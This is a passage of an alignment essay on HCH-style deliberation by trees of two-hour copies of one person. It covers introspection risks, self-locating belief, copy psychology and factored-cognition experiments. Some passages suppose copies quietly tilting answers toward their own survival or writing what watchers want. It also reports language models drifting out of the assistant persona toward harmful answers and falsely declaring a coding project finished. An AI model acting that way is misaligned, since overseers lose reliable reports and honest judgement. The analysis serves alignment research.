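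Eleven of the 60 changed in the opposite way, losing interest in things they used to enjoy or the will to pursue their goals. As with the hibernating crews in Antarctica, checkers might find this harder to notice, and could even mistake it for wisdom.

### From watching thoughts to using them

Someone working on a proof pays attention to the proof, whereas someone doing insight meditation watches thoughts appear and disappear without following them. Some forms of meditation are meant to loosen a person's sense of self, so it's not surprising that they sometimes do. In the UCL survey, people who practised only insight meditation and similar techniques were more likely to report a particularly unpleasant experience. Someone deliberating can also write, look things up and turn to an easier problem, while a meditator usually tries to stay with whatever comes up. 62% of Lindahl and colleagues'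 participants reported changes in their sleep, which often meant sleeping less, and many thought the silence and isolation of retreats had contributed to their difficulties. People could deliberate for a long time while still sleeping normally and talking to others.

Analytical meditation, in which people reason about a topic such as impermanence, is closer to Hugh's work. Of the 60 people, 25 had tried it, and it was one of the main practices at the onset of difficulties for only one. Concentration meditation was a main practice at onset for 20 of the 57 who had tried it. But analytical meditation had been a main lifetime practice for just two of the 60, compared with 30 for concentration, which is too few to show whether it is any safer.

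Hugh would also have to introspect to answer some questions. For example, he can hardly decide whether he values honesty for its own sake without examining his own reactions. The survey of regular meditators linked unpleasant experiences to repetitive negative thinking, which overlaps with rumination and can happen to people who never meditate.

An experiment could separate the effects of introspection from those of the rest of a retreat. Everyone would spend ten days at the same center, with the same silence, food and hours of sleep. Half, chosen at random, would meditate by observing their minds for ten hours a day, and the other half would spend those hours on philosophical problems. If 3% of the meditators and 1% of the philosophy group were still impaired a month later, researchers would need about 770 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Together, the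 participants would spend about 154,000 hours meditating or thinking.

### Who is left to answer the survey

Surveys of regular meditators miss people who quit, so they can understate how common distressing experiences are. Suppose 1,000 people try meditation and 300 have a distressing experience. If half of those 300 stop, and a fifth of the others stop because they are busy or bored, 710 people are still meditating, and 150 of them, or 21%, have had such an experience. A survey advertised as being about bad experiences can overstate the rate. If people who have had one are twice as likely to take part, a survey of the same 710 meditators would produce a figure of 35%. Goldberg and colleagues reduced both problems by first asking a broad sample of Americans whether they had ever meditated.

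People who go on retreats are more strongly self-selected than people who answer surveys. They have usually tried meditation, liked it and felt well enough to do more, so they would probably cope better with prolonged introspection than a random member of the public. But the designers of a long deliberation could also select its participants, for example by choosing someone who has gone on long retreats for twenty years without any trouble. That person would probably be resilient, but might also have come to believe that the self is an illusion, and would bring that belief to every question about what people are owed.

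## How a copy might react to being temporary and one of many

Someone who thinks the self is an illusion might stay calm on learning that he is one of a million copies and has two hours left to exist, but Hugh might not. Nobody has ever been a copy, so the evidence is indirect and comes from arguments about what a copy should believe, forecasts about societies of copies, and people who have lost their memory.

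### How sure Hugh should be that he is the original

Every copy of Hugh remembers being Hugh, so he can't tell from his memories whether he is the original. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a similar problem. Dr. Evil is on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when his enemies send him a message saying that they have made an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate is in a replica of his battlestation, reading the same message, and they will torture him unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that they never lie. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he is just as likely to be the duplicate as the original.

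The general principle is that if several people in the same world have experiences they can't tell apart, each should think he is equally likely to be any of them. With N copies and one original, each should put the chance that he is the original at 1/(N + 1), or about one in a million if there are a million copies.

This applies even if nobody tells Hugh that he is a copy. Suppose he knows that the designers will run a million copies of him, and they take the snapshot while he sits in a plain room waiting for his first question. If every copy wakes up in an identical room, 1,000,001 people will remember sitting down there. Each of them, including the original, should be almost certain that he is a copy.

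Elga argues for equal chances with a case in which researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, though they duplicate him whatever the result. When Al wakes up, he should think there is a 10% chance of heads. He should still think so if he learns that he is Al, because the coin had no effect on the duplication. Elga's third claim is that the chance also stays at 10% if he learns only that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. The last two claims give

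P(heads, Al) / [P(heads, Al) + P(tails, Al)] = P(heads, Al) / [P(heads, Al) + P(tails, duplicate)] = 0.1.

The two fractions are equal only if "tails, Al" and "tails, duplicate" are equally likely. Tails has a 90% chance, so each has a 45% chance. The two heads cases then have a 5% chance each, so the man who wakes up has a 50% chance of being Al.

To defend the third claim, Elga supposes that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes up has Al's memories, so he learns nothing about the coin from waking up. If he trusted his memory of being Al, he would always conclude that the coin had landed heads.

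Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) think this is circular, because it works only if Al already considers himself equally likely to be either man. Brian Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga treats not knowing the odds as knowing that they are even. He also shows that the principle conflicts with standard probability theory when there are infinitely many copies. In his story, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many immortal duplicates of a woman called Morgan. Dr. Evil decides that she couldn't handle eternity, so he wipes the duplicates' memories every fifty years, which in effect limits the length of each session. Morgan's chance of being any particular duplicate is then zero, but the separate chances should add up to one, because she is certain to be one of them.

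HCH with unlimited copies has this problem, but any tree someone could build would not. The exact number of copies also matters little to the designers, because Hugh only has to take seriously the idea that he is a copy for it to affect what he writes.

### How the discovery could change his answers

A copy might despair, as people sometimes do over ultimate questions, or he might refuse to work. With two hours left, he may prefer to think about his daughter instead of fish. Copies from the same snapshot would tend to refuse the same questions, so a whole branch of the tree could return nothing. The designers would notice a blank page, but it would be harder to spot an answer he wrote in ten minutes to leave the rest of the session for his own thoughts.

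He might also try to bargain for more time, though in weak HCH he can't negotiate, and the copy who reads his plea can't extend anyone's session. But the top node's answer can have an effect if an AI is going to act on it. Copies who all resent the two-hour limit could each tilt their answers slightly toward giving copies longer lives, and they wouldn't need to agree on this because they would all have the same idea.

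Wei Dai raised the related worry that an idealized person might look after himself instead of the person he was copied from. If the designers ask what would be best for Hugh, a copy may answer with his own interests in mind. Selfishness would also weaken ordinary incentives. If the designers promise Hugh $1,000 if his answers are good, a selfish copy who sees a one-in-a-million chance that he is the one who will collect it should value the promise at a tenth of a cent.

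A copy might be able to undo this shift. *Where do selfish values come from?* contrasts a machine that would lock in whatever values it has with a person who might decide that a change in his values was a mistake and go back to the earlier ones. Before the snapshot, Hugh wanted things to go well for the man who would walk out of the room, and a copy could decide to keep wanting that. According to the essay, someone who returned to the values he had before his first observation would no longer be selfish at all.

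Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that an idealized person might conclude that he is probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a future economy of "ems", people's brains running on computers. He expects ems in unusual situations to be especially loyal and reliable because they suspect they are in a simulation. That may be useful to an employer, but a loyal copy of Hugh might write what he thinks the people watching him want to read. The designers want his honest judgement, including when he thinks they are wrong.

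Someone else could exploit the same uncertainty. Suppose a rival steals Hugh's snapshot, runs three million copies of him in identical rooms with the same questions, and punishes those whose answers it dislikes. If Hugh knows this, then by Elga's principle a copy in the designers' tree of a million should think there is a 75% chance that he is in one of the rival's rooms, which gives him a selfish reason to write what the rival wants. The designers could respond by running more copies, but the rival could do the same. Elga noticed this problem with Dr. Evil, who could protect himself by filling his battlestation with duplicates who would suffer if they surrendered. Elga was uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race". The designers would be safer keeping the snapshot secret.

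A kind Hugh could damage the tree more than a selfish one. Every question he sends creates people who will exist for two hours. In the tree with ten sub-questions per copy and six levels below the top, a single question from the top node leads to 111,111 copies. If he thinks creating them is wrong, he will answer the question alone, and the tree will consist of one man thinking for an afternoon.

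He may also be right to worry. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds a conscious brain emulation called Emma. The company often resets her to an earlier state and lets her hand parts of a problem to copies who exist just long enough to solve them. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, including destroying copies of her, deceiving her and making her work without her free consent. They doubt that pleasant experiences could make up for this, especially since a gift to one copy doesn't compensate another. This matters most if somebody actually runs the copies. An AI that only estimates what the tree would conclude might not create anyone, although the Hugh it reasons about could have the same moral worries.

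### Consulting people who don't know they are advisers

Christiano's later proposal, the chain of later selves, is meant to prevent these reactions by relying on people who can't tell their situation from ordinary life.

Dai asked how anyone could get advice from such a person, since somebody in the distant future is busy with his own life and isn't thinking about Hugh's problems. The obvious method is to copy him, put the copy in a virtual room, explain Hugh's situation and ask what Hugh should do. But the copy would then know that he isn't living an ordinary life.

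Christiano replied that the AI would ask him what he wants his own future to look like, not ask him about Hugh. He would answer much as he might instruct any assistant. If the AI then couldn't give him that future, it would go back and consider a different history. He wouldn't know this was about to happen, and would think he had only told his AI what he wanted.

This is a good answer if people judge their futures honestly, but someone like Maria may not, because she would never exist if the AI rejected her history.

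The remedy is also hard to apply to a tree of two-hour Hughs, because people don't send questions to copies of themselves on an ordinary afternoon. The designers would have to lie to each Hugh about where the answers came from. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company finds that Emma does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. "Lena", a 2021 short story by the writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia entry about an early scan of a man's brain. Companies value the scan because the man was cheerful and cooperative when he was scanned, while most other scans wake up in terror. Both stories are fiction, so they are not evidence of how often copies would panic, but they show why a company might choose a cheerful snapshot and keep the copies ignorant.

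Lying to the copies about what they are would wrong them and would also affect their answers. Asked what people owe to digital minds, a Hugh who believes he is flesh and blood may answer quite differently from one who knows he isn't.

### Whether a copy could accept ending

Hanson's ems know they are copies and mostly don't mind. At the start of a working day, an em makes copies called "spurs", which do much of the ems' work. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, a spur lasts only a few hours before it ends or retires. Hanson expects ems to see a spur's ending as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as a death.

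This forecast is about an unusual group. In Hanson's account, most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people, and competition is fierce. Someone who panicked on finding himself a spur would be a poor worker, so employers would stop copying him. Most people might therefore hate being a spur even if Hanson is right. A 2016 Econlib critique argues that he greatly overstates the quality of ems' lives. Still, the designers need only one suitable person, and they can also choose him for staying calm about being a spur.

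In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason for copies to be calm. He argued that what matters in survival is that somebody in the future has your memories, intentions and character, whether or not that person is strictly you. One of his examples is a sleeping pill he had taken, which let him stay awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. Nobody would remember his thoughts from that half-hour, but someone almost exactly like him would wake up in the morning. Few people would see falling asleep after such a pill as dying.

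A two-hour human is in a similar position as long as the original Hugh is still alive. He loses whatever he thought in those two hours and didn't write down, and a man with the rest of his memories goes on living. Parfit said that coming to believe his own theory had made him care less about his death.

In *Death and the Self* (2018), Shaun Nichols and colleagues tested whether such beliefs have this effect more widely. They surveyed Hindus, Westerners, lay Buddhists from Tibet and Bhutan, and Tibetan Buddhist monastics. The monastics denied most strongly that a person has a self that lasts through time, so Nichols and colleagues expected them to fear death least. Instead, the monastics feared it significantly more than any other group. They were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer.

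The monastics differed from the other groups in many ways besides this belief, and people who fear death may be drawn to a tradition where death is discussed a lot. They may also have accepted the doctrine as an argument without feeling that it was true. Even so, the result makes it risky to choose Hugh because he says that the self is an illusion. He could say so sincerely and still be terrified in his second hour, or put himself ahead of everyone else. The result is weaker evidence about how he would feel if he knew that the original Hugh was still alive at home, because the monastics were thinking about ordinary death.

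### People who can't form new memories

Memory loss is the nearest thing to a reset in real life. In transient global amnesia, people suddenly become unable to form lasting memories, usually for several hours. They still know who they are and can hold a conversation, but they soon forget it and typically keep asking the same few questions, such as where they are and how they got there. In 2011 the radio program *Radiolab* broadcast the story of a woman who had nearly the same conversation with her daughter about every minute and a half.

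These people can't get used to their situation, because they don't remember hearing about it. Copies in a tree would have the same problem if the snapshot came from a Hugh who didn't know he would be copied, because each copy would be hearing the news for the first time. A copy of a Hugh who did know would at least start with the explanation.

The British conductor Clive Wearing has lived with far worse amnesia since a brain infection in 1985. He forgets most things in less than half a minute. He repeatedly wrote in his diary that he had just woken up for the first time, and he crossed out earlier entries with the same claim. He recognized his own handwriting but couldn't believe that he had been conscious when he wrote them.

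That is an unsettling precedent for a scheme in which each copy depends on notes from copies he doesn't remember being. But Wearing couldn't remember any explanation of where the entries came from, whereas Hugh could keep one in mind for his whole session. The infection also severely damaged Wearing's brain, so it's hard to say how much of his distress came from forgetting alone. He still loved his wife and could still play the piano, so what he cared about didn't depend on remembering the previous minute.

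A minor operation under sedation is a closer match to Parfit's pill. Some sedatives leave patients awake enough to follow instructions but unable to remember much afterwards. Patients usually know this in advance and agree to it anyway. But they also expect to go home, and a copy of Hugh can't expect that.

### Letting the copies continue

A session limit only has to stop a copy from answering after two hours, so he can go on existing after that. In a purely hypothetical deliberation, the designers could, without using any more resources, define each copy as living a long and pleasant life after he answers, as long as he can't send any more messages.

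If the designers actually ran the tree, giving each copy of Hugh another forty years would take about 175,000 times as much computing as his two hours of work. Storing him would take far fewer resources. Hanson thinks ems would have the resources to save a copy of themselves every five minutes, so saving one at the end of each session should be feasible in the kind of world he describes. A Hugh who expects somebody to restart him one day has less reason to despair, provided he trusts the designers. He also has more reason to be selfish, because he may have to live in the world his answers help to shape.

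Whatever they promise him, the designers should choose someone who understands the plan, has agreed to it and has had several months to get used to it before they take the snapshot. They could then use the real Hugh to test how a copy might react. They would take the snapshot in the plain room, leave him there, and give him his first question without any sign that he is the original. If he follows Elga's reasoning, he will be nearly certain that he is a copy, and the designers will see how he works while believing that. The test would end after two hours, when he could open the door and go home.

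They could repeat the test with a new snapshot each time, but it would gradually become less informative. After walking out of the room fifty times, Hugh might find it hard to believe he could ever be a copy. The copies from the next snapshot would also remember walking out fifty times, and might sit down to work just as confidently.

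## Whether short sessions can do the work of long thought

Even a copy who accepts existing for only two hours may need longer than that to understand the question. The designers could give him a day, or a year if a day isn't enough, but each extension brings back some of the dangers the limit was meant to remove. A short limit therefore protects Hugh only if copies can answer hard questions within it.

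Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives a reason to think short sessions could do the work of long thought. Factored cognition means dividing thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. A person with 15 minutes and a computer can't learn a field of physics they have never heard of, but a tree of such people, each with 100 copies to call on, could do much more. Ought wanted to know which questions, if any, this method couldn't answer.

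### An hour with helpers, or a hundred years alone

Rafael Harth compared a copy at the top of the tree, who has an hour, with one person who thinks about the same question for a hundred years. Both break the question into smaller ones, as people do even when they multiply 12 by 17 in their heads. The tree's advantage or disadvantage must therefore come from something other than breaking up the question.

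Harth thought the copy's main handicap was how rarely he can switch between asking and answering. Someone choosing a present for a friend might think of things connected with her hobby, realize that she would pick better ones herself, and only then ask what she likes but knows little about. They couldn't have started with that question. The long-lived thinker can go through this cycle millions of times, while the copy gets each answer immediately but has only an hour.

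In Harth's simple model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, so after n questions it has grown by a factor of

(1 + c)ⁿ.

Suppose the copy asks 20 questions in his hour and each answer adds 10% to his understanding, which grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or 6.7. The solitary thinker has to work out every answer himself, so suppose he gains only a thousandth as much from each question. He catches up after about 19,000 questions. At one question a minute, that takes eight weeks of full-time work, which leaves him nearly the whole century.

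With a second hour, the copy's understanding would grow by a factor of 45 instead of 6.7. A problem that needs ten times as much understanding takes him about 24 more questions, or a little over an hour. On these invented numbers, harder problems raise the session limit, but slowly. Harth acknowledged that real progress is much less smooth.

The model also suggests why there might be a limit to how hard a question the tree can answer. A copy can answer a slightly harder question than the copies below him can, as long as they answer correctly, and so on up the tree. But at some level of difficulty, he runs out of time before he understands the question well enough to know what to ask them, and more copies don't help.

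He could ask other copies which questions to ask. Harth doubted this would work, because finding the perfect questions is probably about as hard as answering the original one. When he got stuck on a problem himself, he usually needed a new angle, and he suspected that finding one might be most of the work of solving it.

The copy's other handicap is that he learns from the tree only through text. A branch may do a thousand hours of work, but he reads only its answer and doesn't acquire the intuitions its members built up. He may also never hear about a side discovery that mattered more than the answer. Harth believed that one of the main concepts in his series of essays started as a footnote.

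Harth concluded that HCH probably wouldn't be superintelligent, even in the strong version where copies can go back to each other with further questions. He was 85% confident that Ought wouldn't get people with 30 minutes each to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. A defender of the approach didn't expect a small group to manage this either, but thought Ought had chosen tasks that would be impressive to complete, so failure wouldn't show that the approach couldn't work.

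### Mathematics that takes more than a day to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged Christiano with a similar problem. Each copy starts out knowing only arithmetic, can learn to understand algebra in a day, and exists only for that day. Yudkowsky asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that takes into account how the slope of the error changes in every direction, without writing out the enormous table of those changes.

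Yudkowsky chose this method because it has no obvious everyday comparison. A copy might understand a second derivative by thinking about acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor could explain this method well enough for someone to use it in a design. Even if such a metaphor existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

The copies might still produce the method by following rules none of them understood, but then their decency would have no effect on the result, which was Yudkowsky's earlier objection.

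Christiano answered that they should find simple tasks on which they expected different results and run the experiment. He thought people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face. Zhu made the even more optimistic claim that someone who knew only arithmetic could eventually prove Fermat's last theorem.

The designers could avoid part of the problem by choosing a Hugh who already knows calculus, but that doesn't help with a subject the copies invent during the deliberation. For a new subject, the designers might let one copy study it for 300 hours, examine him, and store him as a second snapshot. Later copies could then start their two hours already knowing the subject.

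The copy who studies would be exempt from the two-hour limit, so the designers would have to watch him for the same changes as any long-lived thinker. He would probably keep his values through 300 hours of calculus, but it's harder to be confident of this with 300 hours of moral philosophy, which is a large part of what the deliberation is for.

### A long thinker or a bureaucracy

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed practising on AI models that already know more than their users about a subject such as health, by finding ways to get the best advice out of them. In the discussion of the paper, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, compared this to a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together, where only the owner knows what she wants and only the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write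 a much better contract than the two of them together.

One reply was that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert, and that HCH might provide the same benefit. Wentworth called HCH "more like an infinite bureaucracy" and saw no reason to expect this benefit from it, since nobody in HCH thinks for a long time.

The defenders agreed that a tree of short sessions isn't structured like one person's long thought, but thought it might still achieve as much. Their example was someone choosing where to buy a house from hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighborhoods. One person with enough time could examine them all, or many clones could each check one thing about one neighborhood, such as safety, while others combined the reports. Wentworth replied that this assumes problems can be divided up.

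That assumption fits the house example much better than the contract example. A clone can look up crime figures without knowing anything about house prices, but it's hard to judge a contract clause without understanding both the law and the business. Christiano said that people could think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time if all went well, but that nobody knew whether it would.

In a later discussion, Wentworth argued that real bureaucracies work badly even though most of their staff mean well, because people rarely find good ways to divide a new problem. Wei Dai thought the comparison was unfair to HCH, because economists attribute much of the inefficiency of organizations to people wanting different things, and copies of one person mostly want the same thing.

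Another participant answered with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do, until they agreed that anyone could do anything as long as they paid the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They had trusted each other to be honest, but nobody had known how much a particular outing was worth to somebody else. Copies of Hugh know each other's tastes far better than housemates do, but a copy who has just spent two hours on contract law knows things the copy above him wouldn't think to ask about.

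### The cost of handing work over

A participant in the same discussion who had worked on many engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only by constantly explaining things to each other. If a hundred people replaced them, each with a tenth of the time, he expected the project to collapse.

Part of every session goes to reading earlier copies' notes. Assuming this takes 90 minutes per session, the table shows how many sessions would add up to 29.2 million hours of new work, the total for ten thousand years.

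| Session limit | Share left for progress | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 25% | 58.4 million |
| 4 hours | 63% | 11.7 million |
| 8 hours | 81% | 4.5 million |
| 80 hours (two working weeks) | 98% | 372,000 |

With these notes, two-hour copies need more than three times as many total hours as eight-hour copies to do the same work. That may not matter in a hypothetical deliberation with unlimited copies.

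It matters much more if the notes keep growing. Suppose every hour of new work adds one minute to what the next copy has to read. A chain of two-hour copies can then accumulate at most 120 hours of work, because reading the notes from that much work takes the whole session. For eight-hour copies, the limit is 480 hours. For two-hour copies to reach 29.2 million hours, each hour of work could add only about a quarter of a millisecond of reading.

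So no copy can read everything the others have learned. But no mathematician has read all of mathematics either, and they still make progress by relying on theorems whose proofs they haven't checked. The session limit therefore depends on how much one person has to keep in mind at once to take the next step. This may be a page for a house purchase and months of study for a new branch of mathematics.

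### Programming in ten-minute turns

In late 2018, 103 programmers took part in an experiment on how well people can work in very short sessions. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the experiment, which grew out of a suggestion by Buck Shlegeris. Each player had ten minutes to work on a mathematical programming problem, then left their code and notes for a new player who hadn't seen it. One of the simpler problems of this kind is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each problem in the experiment would have taken a player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

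The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, over about 290 turns, which averages 72 minutes per problem, so many of them could probably have solved more by working alone. But Goldhaber and Evans didn't test this, and the work was spread very unevenly, since 15 of the 40 problems had no more than five players.

On one problem, three players in a row built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, the answer was off by only about a hundred-millionth. The longest chain had 41 players, who made a lot of progress but never found the mistake, which was in one line of code. They had almost seven hours between them, but no single player had enough time to understand the program and find the mistake.

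One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten-minute turn reading. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for whoever came next. A reader suggested telling one player in every few to do only this, because someone who arrives hoping to write code may notice too late that the notes need work.

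The game was harder than HCH in some ways. The players had different habits, most tried only a few problems, and they had no agreed system for dividing up the work. Copies of Hugh would share his habits, and the designers could train him in a good system before taking the snapshot. But the player with the ten-page document thought the game felt a lot like returning to one's own unfinished project, so knowing the author's habits may not save Hugh's copies much reading.

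Goldhaber later said that the result wasn't very informative about factored cognition, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused it. Rohin Shah, who is fairly optimistic about dividing up work, hadn't expected much from ten-minute turns. Before anyone played, he predicted that a problem he might solve in five hours would take a relay more than 250 hours, or 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, and later said he would have been much more hopeful about 30-minute turns.

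This is good evidence that ten minutes is too short for beginners taking turns at a programming problem. It doesn't show how much better they would do with two hours, since nobody varied the length of the turns. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving some chains of players ten minutes each, others 30 minutes and others two hours, with the same total time per problem, and comparing them with people who worked alone.

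### Judging an argument in pieces

Ought's later experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), limited what people could see instead of how long they had. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and backed those with short quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted against each step. Other people then judged one step each, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. If they rejected any step, the whole claim counted as false.

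Ought analyzed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

Ought chose the rules for combining people's judgements after seeing the data, which makes the method look better than it was. Even judges who saw only the claim reached 55% when Ought chose their rules the same way. With other reasonable rules, the result for the full arguments was 55% or 59%. People often disagreed widely about the same step.

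The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". The full review made it fairly clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. People wrongly accepted nine false claims under one set of rules, and in eight of those cases they hadn't noticed that necessary evidence was missing. A copy of Hugh who checks one step of an argument could easily make this mistake, because he can't see what the other copies left out.

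The experiment also left out what Harth considered the hardest part, working out how to approach an unfamiliar question. Experts who had read the whole review divided up the arguments. The experiment tested whether people can check a ready-made argument piece by piece, and they could do so only some of the time.

### Language models that start again

Ought later moved on to software that combines many small calls to language models. These models are the nearest thing to a working tree of copies, because programmers can start any number of them from the same state. A model keeps the current conversation in a limited space called its context window, and starting a new conversation resets it.

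In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models received either complete instructions at the start or the same instructions in pieces, one per message. On average, they did 39% worse when the instructions were spread over several messages. When they received all the pieces in one message, they did about 95% as well as with the original instructions, so splitting the instructions had lost very little information.

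The models' best attempts were only slightly worse in conversation, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They often guessed at a solution before they had all the information, then relied too much on that guess. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to collect everything they have said so far and start a new one. This reset with good notes helps by removing the early guess rather than by relieving tiredness. Limiting the length of a session isn't enough, because a model can settle on a bad guess within the first few messages. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may recover better.

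Models can drift in character as well. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 characters and compared the models' internal activity. In this activity, the characters differed mainly in how far they were from the usual helpful assistant. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about code, but tended to move away from it when users were in emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. The further they moved, the more likely they were to give harmful answers. Keeping their internal activity within its normal range roughly halved harmful answers to users who tried to change their character, with little loss of ability.

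A model that stands in for Hugh would have both kinds of conversation. It might stay in character through a thousand questions about long multiplication but fall out of character during one about what people owe to digital minds. The designers may therefore need to set shorter session limits for some subjects than for others.

Passing work between fresh sessions can succeed if someone organizes it well. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's models built a web application over many sessions. At first, a model would try to do everything at once and run out of space halfway through, so the model in the next session had to guess what had happened. In other cases, a model in a later session saw that much of the application worked and declared the project finished. Anthropic then had the model in the first session write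 a list of more than 200 features, all marked as unfinished. In each later session, the model read the notes, tested the application, worked on one feature and recorded what it had done.

The company reported this itself, without a controlled comparison, but the remedy is what the relay player wanted, a small next step that doesn't require understanding the whole project. MAKER, the system that completed a million steps without an error, used even shorter sessions. Each call to a model made a single move in a puzzle, using a solution method that MAKER's designers had supplied. Both cases suggest that very short sessions can be enough once somebody has divided up the work, but not that they are enough for working out how to divide a question nobody understands.

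None of this is much evidence about human minds. A model doesn't lose sleep or miss its friends, and when it sticks to a bad guess, its training may be the cause. Hugh could also remember a conversation for years without keeping the text in front of him. But if the designers train a model to imitate Hugh, the model's faults will affect the answers directly. It might drift into another character in a session that the real Hugh would have got through easily.

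The designers could test for this by giving Hugh and the model the same questions at the start and end of long sessions. If they agree on 90% of answers at the start, about 200 questions at each point would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement to 80%. The model might need a much shorter limit than Hugh. It could read the notes in seconds, but they would still fill part of its context window, and long enough notes would leave it no room to work.
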